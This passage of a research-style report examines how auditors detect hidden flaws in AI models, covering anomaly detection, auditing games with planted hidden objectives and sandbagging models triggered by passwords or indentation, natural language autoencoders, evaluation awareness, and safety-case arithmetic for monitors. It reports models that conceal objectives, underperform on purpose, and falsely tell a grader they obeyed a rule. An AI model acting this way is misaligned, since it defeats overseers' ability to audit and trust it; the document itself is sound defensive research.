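The methods so far try to estimate the hazard in advance, whereas *mechanistic anomaly detection* would detect it as it occurs. Researchers first explain why a network behaves well on a trusted set of inputs. For each new input, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the output. If it does not, they flag the input, even if the output looks fine. They need to detect when the unexplained part is responsible for an output, but they do not need to understand that part.

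In the largest-number network, for example, a detector would flag the list 3, 1, 4, 2 whether or not the network answered correctly, because the copying step is unreliable for such small numbers. Such lists are rare enough for a person to check them all.

The researchers might explain how the coding assistant writes a secure login page in response to ordinary requests. If a request with an odd phrase then produced a page that looked secure but came from different internal steps, the detector would flag it. A reviewer who read only the code might miss the flaw.

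This idea is attractive but largely undeveloped. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". The author cannot spell out how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Some people at ARC are still optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to explain normal behaviour first.

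"A different explanation" is hard to define. No two inputs produce the same activations, so a strict detector would flag every input, while a lenient one might treat a hidden flaw as normal variation. A simple substitute is to flag inputs with an unusually large remainder. This would probably have caught the scrambled malware request described earlier, because many of the nodes on its scrambled words were error nodes. But the graph for "B O M B" looked ordinary at first, so a detector could easily have missed that case.

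False alarms would also be a problem, as they are for the feature monitors in Grosse's sketch, because most unusual requests are harmless. For example, a request may be unusual only because it involves a rare programming language.

### If the hazard has its own mechanism

Suppose the coding assistant contains a separate mechanism that inserts a hidden flaw after one particular phrase. Nobody has tested the phrase, and the mechanism is inactive without it.

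| Method | Main assumption | Would it reveal the hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | A search can find inputs that cause the flaw | Only if near misses give the search a clue |
| Activation extrapolation | Rare activations follow the pattern of ordinary ones | Probably not |
| Forecasting from smaller tests | Dangerous requests continue the trend seen in tests | No |
| Mechanistic estimation | The explanation includes all the structure that matters | Only if it includes this mechanism |
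| Mechanistic anomaly detection | The explanation of normal behaviour does not also cover the flaw | Possibly, once someone uses the phrase |

The forecast fails because the phrase makes the danger jump from almost impossible to almost certain, with no milder cases in between. Extrapolation has a similar problem, since ordinary activations contain no trace of a mechanism that has never been active. Mechanistic estimation has an advantage because the mechanism is in the weights even when it is inactive. But if the explanation leaves out the mechanism, assuming by default that nothing important is missing will make the estimate too low.

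Anomaly detection is best suited to hazards whose mechanism is separate from that of normal behaviour, and would do worst if the two shared a mechanism. Suppose the assistant writes secure code because it predicts that reviewers will check it, and inserts flaws when it predicts that they won't. The same mechanism then produces both behaviours, so a detector might find nothing unusual. Mechanistic estimation could in principle handle this case, because an accurate explanation of the good behaviour would include the prediction about reviewers. *Returning to ARC* describes a similar case, in which a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

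A correct estimate, like a faithfulness score, applies only to the stated inputs, and an attacker can supply different ones. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input the model might receive in deployment. The estimation method would then have to distinguish extremely small probabilities from zero, which is where current methods are weakest.

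Planted hazards are a practical way to test these methods because they largely solve the problem of finding the true probability. Suppose one team trains a copy of the assistant to insert a flaw when responding to 80% of requests that contain a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one request in a billion. The team can calculate that the planted flaw has a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per request without running a billion requests. A second team that does not know the phrase could then try to estimate the probability or catch the flaw when the phrase appears.

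## What a clean internal audit is worth

Most searches for a hazard inside a model don't find one. That result is more reassuring if the search would probably have found the hazard had it been there. Researchers can estimate that probability by planting problems in models and asking auditors to look for them.

### How much a null result lowers the probability of a hazard

Suppose a team searches the coding assistant for a mechanism that inserts hidden security flaws. Before the search, the team gives the mechanism a probability p of existing. Three more numbers describe the search:

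- c is the chance that the mechanism, if it exists, lies in the part of the network that the team examines.
- s is the chance that the team flags the mechanism if it lies there.
- f is the chance of a false alarm if no such mechanism exists.

The team finds an existing mechanism with probability cs and misses it with probability 1 − cs. By Bayes' rule,

P(hazard | null result) = p(1 − cs) / [p(1 − cs) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

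P(hazard | alarm) = p·cs / [p·cs + (1 − p)f]

These formulas leave out the case where the team misses the real mechanism but raises a false alarm about something else. The omission hardly matters while f is small.

If p is 10%, s is 0.9, f is 0.01 and c is 0.3, the mechanism exists in 100 of 1,000 models and lies in the examined part of 30. The team flags 27 of those 30 and so misses 73 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 9 of the 900 harmless models and passes the other 891. Of the 964 null results, 73 (7.6%) are wrong, while 27 of the 36 alarms (75%) are right.

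| c | Probability of the hazard after a null result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.6% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 4.9% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 1.6% | 90% |

An alarm is therefore much stronger evidence than a null result. At c = 0.3, an alarm multiplies the odds of a hazard by 27, while a null result divides them by less than 1.4. A null result would be as strong as that alarm only if cs were above 96%.

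A better detector hardly helps if the team is looking in the wrong place. With c at 0.3, raising s from 0.9 to a perfect 1 lowers the probability after a null result only from 7.6% to 7.3%. Repeating the search on the same part of the network can't lower it below 7.3%.

How much an alarm raises the probability of a hazard depends mostly on f, which has to be the false alarm rate for the whole audit. If a team checks 1,000 features and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of looking suspicious by accident, at least one will look suspicious in 63% of harmless models. An alarm then raises the probability of a hazard only from 10% to about 11%. A single alarm also isn't enough to make an unlikely hazard likely. If p is one in 1,000 and f is 0.01 again, an alarm at c = 0.3 raises the probability to only 2.6%.

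### Why c is not the share explained

A published score can't be used directly as c. If a sparse autoencoder explains 95% of the variance in a model's activations, it doesn't follow that there is a 95% chance that the mechanism lies in the explained part.

This would be right only if every part of the variance were equally likely to belong to the mechanism. But the autoencoder could miss a mechanism that acts on one request in a million and score just as well, for the same reason that a rare hazard hardly affects a faithfulness score. The share of neurons or computation a team examined has the same problem, because a harmful mechanism may need very few units.

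The true value of c can also be higher than the share of the computation explained. If a team has good evidence that any hidden flaw must involve the assistant's feature for insecure code, examining that one feature could give a high c even though it accounts for a tiny part of the computation. The same audit can therefore have different values of c for different hazards.

### The hidden-objective game

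In an *auditing game*, one team trains a problem into a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The auditors' success rate is an estimate of cs as a whole. They may fail because they looked in the wrong place, or because they looked in the right place and didn't recognise what they saw.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. Its target has a hidden objective of getting high scores from its *reward model*, the system that scores a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in the version they used, researchers first trained the target on synthetic documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as rewarding chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these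 biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. If cs really were 75% and there were no false alarms, a null result would lower a 10% probability to 2.7%. But with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%, so the probability after a null result could be anywhere from about 8% to less than 0.1%. Success also depended heavily on access to the model's training data, so the success rate does not measure what internal tools can do alone.

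Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes AI agents that can play the same auditing game repeatedly, which human auditors can't. An agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools won the hidden-objective game 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. A null result would lower a 10% probability of a hidden objective to 8.8% and 6.1%, respectively. Both interpretability and data search were key to winning. The success rates may be somewhat inflated because Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent.

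Anthropic later released an open replica of the target model, built on Llama. Simple methods that used only the model's outputs failed to uncover the objective, but a sparse autoencoder feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the biases. Nobody ran an auditing game on the replica, so it is unclear whether noticing that feature would have led auditors to the objective.

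### The sandbagging games

The hidden-objective game has no harmless models, so it can't measure f. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) includes harmless models. A red team supplied five models, two of which sandbagged (hid abilities during tests), and a blue team had 160 person-hours to identify those two without doing any training.

One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model unless its prompt began with a secret password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of its tools was indented by the usual four spaces instead of two. The red team gave two of the harmless models odd habits to attract suspicion. One used too many double negatives, and the other switched between languages.

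The blue team classified one model out of five correctly. It correctly flagged Oak, but it also flagged all three harmless models and wrongly concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". An alarm from an auditor who flags every harmless model provides no information. Taylor and colleagues point out that they cannot estimate detection rates from one blue team and ten models, five of which came from a trial game.

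The blue team relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, but its internal evidence was better than its verdict. It had trained linear probes on activations recorded while a model played an honest or a dishonest character. The probes' scores were clearly raised on Cedar across many tasks, more consistently than on any other model. However, double negatives also raised the scores on Oak and on a harmless model, and the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

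The probes did not detect Oak's sandbagging. The team learned not to rely on them when it told Oak to underperform deliberately and the probe scores did not rise. Any team could run this check before trusting a null result. A probe that misses requested sandbagging probably has a low s for unrequested sandbagging too, but passing the check would not prove that s is high.

In a second phase, the blue team could train the models, which requires access to their weights but no understanding of them. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores so much that the team recognised it as a sandbagger. The team also cleared one harmless model but dropped its suspicion of Oak, so it finished with two out of five models correctly identified. Later analysis showed that one demonstration of a hacking challenge would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out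 of time to try it. Harmless models sometimes improved with training too, which is why Taylor and colleagues consider sandbagging easier to remove than to detect.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a pair of models, called a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), to describe activations in words. This newer internal tool resembles a sparse autoencoder with English text in place of the list of active features.

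1. The *verbalizer*, a copy of the model under study, receives an activation h in place of one word in a fixed prompt. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The *reconstructor*, a copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ.
3. The verbalizer receives a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖², so training makes descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to make better estimates.

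The verbalizer initially writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text that produced each activation. This is enough to explain 30% to 40% of the variance, and reward-based training then raises that to between 60% and 80%.

The two copies could in principle develop a private code that only looks like English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

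They also tested whether the descriptions captured something that affects behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a note in its instructions that even answers earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number. It never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. Odd answers became much more common. The setup is fragile, though, and the original behaviour did not appear when they tried it through Anthropic's public interface.

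The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model is reading, and further training doesn't reduce them. Broad themes are correct more often than details, as are claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens compared with those that appear once. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no similar way to check a claim about what the model believes.

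Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training rewards a description for identifying the activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, "the man drinking champagne" may direct you to the right guest at a party even if his glass contains cider.

This objection applies mainly to alarms, which researchers can follow up with other methods. For null results, omissions from the descriptions are a bigger concern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a planted backdoor, even if other tools can detect it. If the coding assistant's hidden flaw had such a trigger, an NLA could describe thousands of activations without mentioning it.

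### Finding the hidden objective with an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of the hidden-objective game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. To win, the auditor had to establish that the target had learned that its odd behaviors were documented biases of reward models. Earlier agents had succeeded with sparse autoencoders trained on the same data as the target, but not with ones trained on data that left out the fictional study. This time, the researchers trained both the NLA and the sparse autoencoder only on generic text.

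Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time when they had an NLA. Without one, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The NLA helped auditors connect the habits to their cause, but it did not help them find significantly more habits.

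Auditors who could search only the early training data, which included the documents about the fictional study, did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help. Auditors who could search all the training data did worse, apparently because they looked mainly in the data from later stages. An NLA raised their success rate. Developers can search their own training data, but a real problem may not come from any one set of documents.

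An NLA finding could be very valuable evidence that a hidden objective is present, but a null result from this test is weak evidence that one is absent. With a success rate of 15% and no false alarms, a null result lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 8.6%.

The test also shows why variance explained is a poor guide to c. The researchers used a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned some of the model's specific biases but not the reward-model motive behind them. Auditors would not know in advance which layer to choose, so the success rate in a real audit may be lower. In a separate comparison, the NLA for Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of five tests of how informative the descriptions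 were. This result is only suggestive, because the models also differ.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used NLAs before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. In one safety test, researchers check whether the model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In a run where it didn't, the model never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but an NLA description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

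To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, awareness appeared in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote anything about being tested. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on a well-known set of programming problems, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

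Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is in a test, so the researchers looked at whether the measure moved as expected. It generally fell when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but the percentages are not estimates of how often the model believes it is in a test.

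The blackmail test also revealed a weakness in the NLA, which detected test awareness less often than the model wrote that it might be in a test. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the model's written statement did not mention a test, so the NLA missed awareness that the researchers knew was there.

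The NLA did find awareness, which matters to a safety argument mostly because it weakens another null result, the model's good behaviour in tests. Awareness weakened the same kind of result for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Do internal tools add anything to behavioural tests?

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) presents the sceptics' case. It argues that a model with terabytes of weights is unlikely to have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Any explanation that short would have to leave out unusual cases, where the risks often lie. In this report's terms, a readable explanation will tend to have a low c for the hazards that matter most.

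They also cite past results in the field. Images meant to show which parts of a picture influenced a network barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in some of its layers with random numbers. One neuron in a language model seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. A months-long study of a 70-billion-parameter model found neurons involved in one task, but they mattered less when the task's format changed slightly.

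Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer methods that start from patterns across many neurons, which can detect or change a property such as honesty without explaining the underlying mechanism. The probes that gave the best signal on Cedar are of this general kind, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism applies more to detailed mechanistic explanations than to all internal evidence.

*AuditBench* provides more recent evidence for the sceptics. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country, or writing code that cheats on its tests. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

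| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up prompts in which the target writes the user's side | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use only the target's outputs. Internal tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. Steering towards honesty did harm partly because it produced false confessions, which the agent wasted time on.

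Sometimes the tool found the right clue but the agent failed to use it. For the model that cheats on tests, a sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, the fairly small model used in these experiments, might have followed the clue. In another case, adding the autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, although two of the output-based tools reached 15.

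Behavioural audits can also work well by themselves when a model is not hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work openly and mixed them with two benign ones. A person working with an automated testing agent classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's report and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, because averages over thousands of transcripts obscured the incriminating examples. The person found those examples by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

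One reply to the sceptics is that many models with planted behaviours reveal them in their outputs. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that auditors using only outputs did better on models that mentioned their planted bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. *Pando* (2026) tested this directly with models trained to explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every internal method. When they were misleading or absent, methods that trace which inputs influenced a decision gave an advantage, but most other internal methods still failed.

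Internal tools are therefore most likely to help with models that don't reveal their reasoning, and such models may become more common. Anthropic has already reported that its newer models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. In one training task that prohibited macros (a way of automating steps), Claude Mythos Preview used one and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The NLA descriptions referred to misleading the task's grader, which the model's written output did not mention. A reader could have caught the false statement by checking the program, but the internal evidence added a likely motive.

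Another possible reply is that internal evidence is harder for a model to fake than an answer to a question. Researchers could ask a model whether a transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but note that it relies on the model's honesty and that the question may lead the model to notice clues it had missed at the time. An NLA receives only one activation, so it has less opportunity to draw new conclusions. The team did not test whether NLAs work better than asking.

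On present evidence, an audit team with limited time should probably start with well-designed prompts. Internal tools may still find some hazards that prompts miss, but an average over 14 planted behaviours can't show how often this would happen with real hazards. Combining internal and behavioural tests also adds less the more often both miss the same hazards.

### How well do planted problems represent real ones?

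A success rate from an auditing game applies to real hazards only if they are about as hard to find as planted ones. Small differences in how researchers plant a problem can change the rate a lot. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents describing the behaviour and given the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% for models with the same behaviours that were trained on example conversations and given the stronger training. Assuming no false alarms, an audit that found nothing would lower a 10% probability of a hidden problem to 5.1% in the first case and 8.0% in the second.

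Planted problems may be too easy to find. Researchers usually add them with a short, narrow round of training, which changes a small and fairly readable part of the model's activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of models trained to conceal a secret word with those of the original models. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models. A harmful tendency that developed gradually throughout training might not stand out this way, and auditors would have no clean original to compare the model with.

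They may also be too hard. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into Cedar and Oak, so the models never had to decide when or how to underperform. A model that worked this out for itself might leave traces in its written reasoning or have a clearer internal representation of what it was doing. But it might also adapt to the auditors' methods. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the gains from interpretability tools in auditing games carry over to behaviours that nobody planted.

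Some evidence comes from problems that arose in ordinary training. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was not a native English speaker. This led researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which only the question had been translated. Such cases show that the tool can find real problems, but we can't calculate a success rate from them because nobody knows how many other problems it missed.

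A possible compromise is to test for things that models learn without anyone planting them, but where researchers know the right answer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers with nine different native languages. A model may well infer the writer's native language because this helps it predict the next word, but its training probably does not encourage it to say so. Researchers can then count how often an NLA reveals the right language. This avoids the artificial training, although a guess about a writer's native language is much simpler than a plan to sabotage code.

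A team could use several methods to plant hidden flaws in 60 copies of the coding assistant, then mix them with harmless copies that have odd habits. Auditors would examine all the copies without knowing which were which. If they found all 60 flaws, the team could be 95% confident that cs was at least 95% for flaws like these. With a 1% false alarm rate, a null result on the real assistant would then lower a 10% probability of a hidden flaw of this kind to about 0.6% or less.

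That figure holds only if a real flaw would resemble the planted ones. If there is a one-in-three chance that a real flaw would be of a different kind that the auditors could not detect, cs falls to about 63% and the probability of a flaw after a null result rises to 4%. Planting more flaws of the same kinds would hardly reduce that probability.

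## Combining partial explanations with other evidence in a safety case

Auditing can lower the probability that a model has a hidden flaw, but some doubt always remains. Engineers in older industries, such as aviation, routinely deal with such doubt. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operating life of an aircraft type, which means at most about one per billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that establishing such a rate by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Regulators still certify aircraft because engineers already have good reason to believe, from how they designed and checked the system, that it has few or no critical faults, so testing only has to support that belief.

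Nobody designed the mechanisms in a trained network, so its developer starts without the confidence that designing them would provide. A mechanistic explanation can supply some of that confidence, but the rest has to come from other evidence in the safety case.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases, Assurance 2.0, starts with a logically sound argument, in which the smaller claims at each step together guarantee the larger one. If a team divides "the assistant is safe" into one claim per hazard, it also needs a *side-claim* that the list of hazards is complete. The developers then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and record how they dealt with each one. They may attach probabilities to the claims, but only after this step. Doubts they cannot remove may stay in the case as residual risks if they justify treating each as small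 enough. The finished case should be *indefeasible*, meaning the developers are confident that no credible new information would change the decision.

Evidence enters a safety case in two steps. The first is a measured result, such as "the circuit gave the network's answer on 99% of 10,000 prompts". The second is a claim the safety case can use, such as "the behaviour outside the circuit is harmless". Inferring the claim from the result needs its own justification, and arguments from faithfulness scores usually fail at this inference.

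Assurance 2.0 leaves probabilities until late because they can hide a broken argument. NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in a safety case and got implausible results from all of them. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) discusses one kind of failure, in which many strong claims outweigh a very weak one. If a team is 95% confident in each of 19 claims but only 5% confident in a twentieth, "the assistant has no hidden trigger", its average confidence is still 90.5%. Under Assurance 2.0, the team would never calculate that average, because it could not accept the twentieth claim as true.

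The method's standard is hard to meet for neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote it mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls, and they say justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works. A team with a partial explanation can't meet that requirement for a whole language model, but it can try to meet it for a narrower claim. Whether it succeeds depends on what it can show about what the explanation leaves out.

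### The remainder as a defeater

A safety case might claim that the coding assistant never turns off the check on a website's security certificate when one company's programmers ask for a login page. A reviewer could attach this defeater to the claim: "Something outside the explanation can make the assistant turn off the check." The claim then counts as unsupported, though not as false, until the team resolves the defeater.

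The team might remove the defeater, either by showing that it is wrong or by changing the system so that it no longer applies. For instance, the company could have the assistant fill in a login template that includes the certificate check and that the assistant can't edit. The unexplained part of the network then couldn't cause this hazard, whatever it did, so the doubt would be resolved without anyone learning more about the network.

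If the team cannot exclude the hazard, it might be able to bound how often the hazard occurs. In the transplant experiment described earlier, 300 attempts to cause a flaw by inserting unexplained activations all failed, which gave 95% confidence that such transplants cause a flaw at most about 1% of the time. The team would have to change "never" in its claim to a rate. It would also face a new defeater, that the 300 transplants may not represent the states the remainder takes in real use.

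The last option is to accept the doubt as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this only if the chance of having wrongly dismissed the doubt, combined with the worst possible consequences, falls below a set threshold. The company might accept the risk if a security engineer reads every login page before release. A search that found nothing is a weaker reason, because its value depends on how likely the search was to find a problem if one existed.

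Small doubts also add up. Bloomfield and Rushby call a risk "minor" if it is acceptable alone but could exceed the threshold when combined with similar risks, so ten might be fine but a hundred might not. This is a problem for explanations with many small gaps. If a network has 1,000 unexplained features and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to the hazard, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 1%.

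### What a 1% doubt costs

If the team is 99% confident that the assistant's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, planning for about one failure in 10,000 uses can still be far too optimistic, as *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) shows.

Let y be the claimed failure rate and x the doubt about the claim. If the team knows nothing about what happens when the claim is wrong, it has to allow for a system that always fails in that case. If the claim is right, the rate could still be as high as y. Therefore

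P(failure on the next use) ≤ (1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

With x = 0.01 and y = 0.0001, the limit is 0.0101, or about 1 in 99. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt, x. Even if the team lowered its claimed rate, y, to zero, the limit would only fall to 1 in 100.

To support an overall figure of 1 in 1,000, the team would have to be 99.91% confident in its claim of 1 in 10,000. For an overall figure of 1 in 100,000, it would need more than 99.999% confidence in a rate lower than that. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that experts would express such confidence, or be believed if they did.

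Assuming that the system always fails if the claim is wrong is very pessimistic, and a team can sometimes replace this assumption. If the team could show that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100 even when the claim is wrong, the overall limit would improve from 1 in 99 to about 1 in 5,000. Bloomfield and colleagues mention caps like this but warn that they are harder to defend. One defence would be a proof that limits what the unexplained remainder can do, so even a proof of a loose limit could help more than a better average score.

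Ordinary testing can also help a lot. If the team checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no flaw, it can largely rule out very high failure rates. Applying Bayes' rule to the worst case that remains gives a limit of about 1 in 9,000. But this works only if the testers would recognise every flaw and the 300 requests are typical of real use. An attacker who knows a trigger phrase can put it in every request, so the failure rate for that attacker could be 100%.

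### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

Safety engineers often add a second system that can prevent an accident if the first one fails. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody expected it to be free of faults, and it was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and much simpler.

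Multiplying the failure rates of two such channels usually underestimates how often both fail, because some demands are hard for both. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands will generally fail together more than once in a million. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to multiply safely when the second channel is simple enough that it might be perfect, in the sense of never having the critical failure, however long it runs.

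Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that channel B is imperfect.

1. If B is perfect, the two channels never fail together.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does.
3. B is either perfect or not, whatever the current demand is. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A on this demand therefore says nothing about whether B is perfect.

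It follows that

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

In practice, people have to estimate both numbers, and the same mistake can affect both estimates, for example if the designers misunderstood what the whole system was supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes common to both channels. With p_A = 1 in 1,000, p_B = 1 in 100 and C = 1 in 100,000, the limit is about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from C, so making B more likely to be perfect could at most halve the limit.

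For claims that are themselves uncertain, they also report the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If a team is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is, it can be 85% confident that their product is below 1 in 100 million.

### When an explanation could support "possibly perfect"

For the coding assistant, channel A could be the assistant itself and channel B a monitor that blocks dangerous answers. To be perfect for the certificate hazard, the monitor would have to block every answer that turns off the check, for every request in the stated set, but it would not have to catch any other kind of flaw.

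A partial explanation might support this if the hazard has to pass through one small component. Suppose the developer builds the assistant so that a small separate network must approve every certificate setting, and researchers prove how that network behaves on all its possible inputs. Their explanation covers only a tiny part of the system, but it is complete for the component that the hazard must pass through. p_B would then reflect doubts about the definition of the hazard, the proof software, and whether a setting could take effect without approval.

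An ordinary program that scans the code for the forbidden setting might do the same job and would be easier to verify. A mechanistic explanation is more useful when the hazard is hard to recognise in the output, but such a hazard is also harder to define well enough for a proof.

Most current interpretability monitors could not serve as channel B in this argument. If a monitor missed even one planted flaw, it is imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the limit is p_A. Littlewood and Rushby say that a single failure in testing destroys the claim of perfection and that the developer must replace the whole channel. Even catching all 60 planted flaws would not be enough, because it shows only that the monitor probably misses fewer than 5% of similar flaws, not that it is likely to be perfect.

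A monitor that misses one flaw in five may still prevent a lot of harm. To claim that benefit, the team has to estimate how often the monitor and the assistant's other safeguards fail on the same requests.

*Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends this work to a less demanding version of the argument, in which the channel need only be "quasi-perfect", meaning roughly that it either has no faults or almost never fails. In a simple form of the bound, p_B becomes the probability that the channel is not quasi-perfect, and the channel's tiny failure rate is added to the product. This version suits a partial explanation when researchers have bounded the unexplained remainder but not eliminated it.

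If an attacker can make the assistant write the flaw at will, p_A is 1 and all the protection comes from channel B. A p_B of 1% then means a 1% chance that the attacker can get the flaw past channel B.

### Shared errors

Developers rarely have a second channel that might be perfect. They usually combine several imperfect kinds of evidence, such as behavioural tests, internal audits and knowledge of how they trained the model. If two arguments for the same claim are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts:

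doubt in the claim = doubt in the first argument × doubt in the second

With 95% confidence in one argument and 90% in the other, the combined doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%. This depends on a side-claim that the two arguments are independent and cover enough ground. If the team is only 90% confident in that side-claim, its overall confidence falls from 99.5% to about 89.5%, slightly below the 90% it had in the second argument alone. The calculation is cautious, since two overlapping arguments can't justify less confidence than one of them alone, but it shows how much the overall confidence depends on the side-claim.

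The combined confidence from two arguments can vary widely depending on how much the concerns they address overlap. Two arguments that each give 49% confidence give 74% together if they are independent, 49% if they address exactly the same concerns, and 98% if they address entirely different ones.

Suppose behavioural tests and an internal audit would each miss 20 of 100 possible hidden flaws. If their misses were independent, both would miss only four. Now suppose the auditors recorded activations on the same prompts that the testers used, and ten of the flaws have triggers that appear in none of those prompts. Both methods miss all ten. Each also misses ten of the other 90, and they both miss about one of those by chance, so about 11 flaws escape both methods. If the probability of a flaw was 10% to begin with and there are no false alarms, two clean results lower it to 1.2%, compared with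 0.4% if the misses were independent. One clean result would have lowered it to 2.2%.

A shared definition can cause the same problem. A team might use one language model to plant flaws, label features and judge the assistant's code. If that model does not recognise some kind of flaw, the team could miss it at all three stages. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar case in conventional software, where the program and the criteria for passing its tests are both based on the same specification. With their invented numbers, a faulty program passes its tests 33% of the time, or 13% if the team first confirms that it can properly test against the specification.

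Shared errors can defeat safeguards that look separate. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005, although its other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one it rated healthier. That computer produced the correct commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft ignored its warning unless both computers had failed. All of these safeguards depended on the same mistaken test of whether a computer was healthy.

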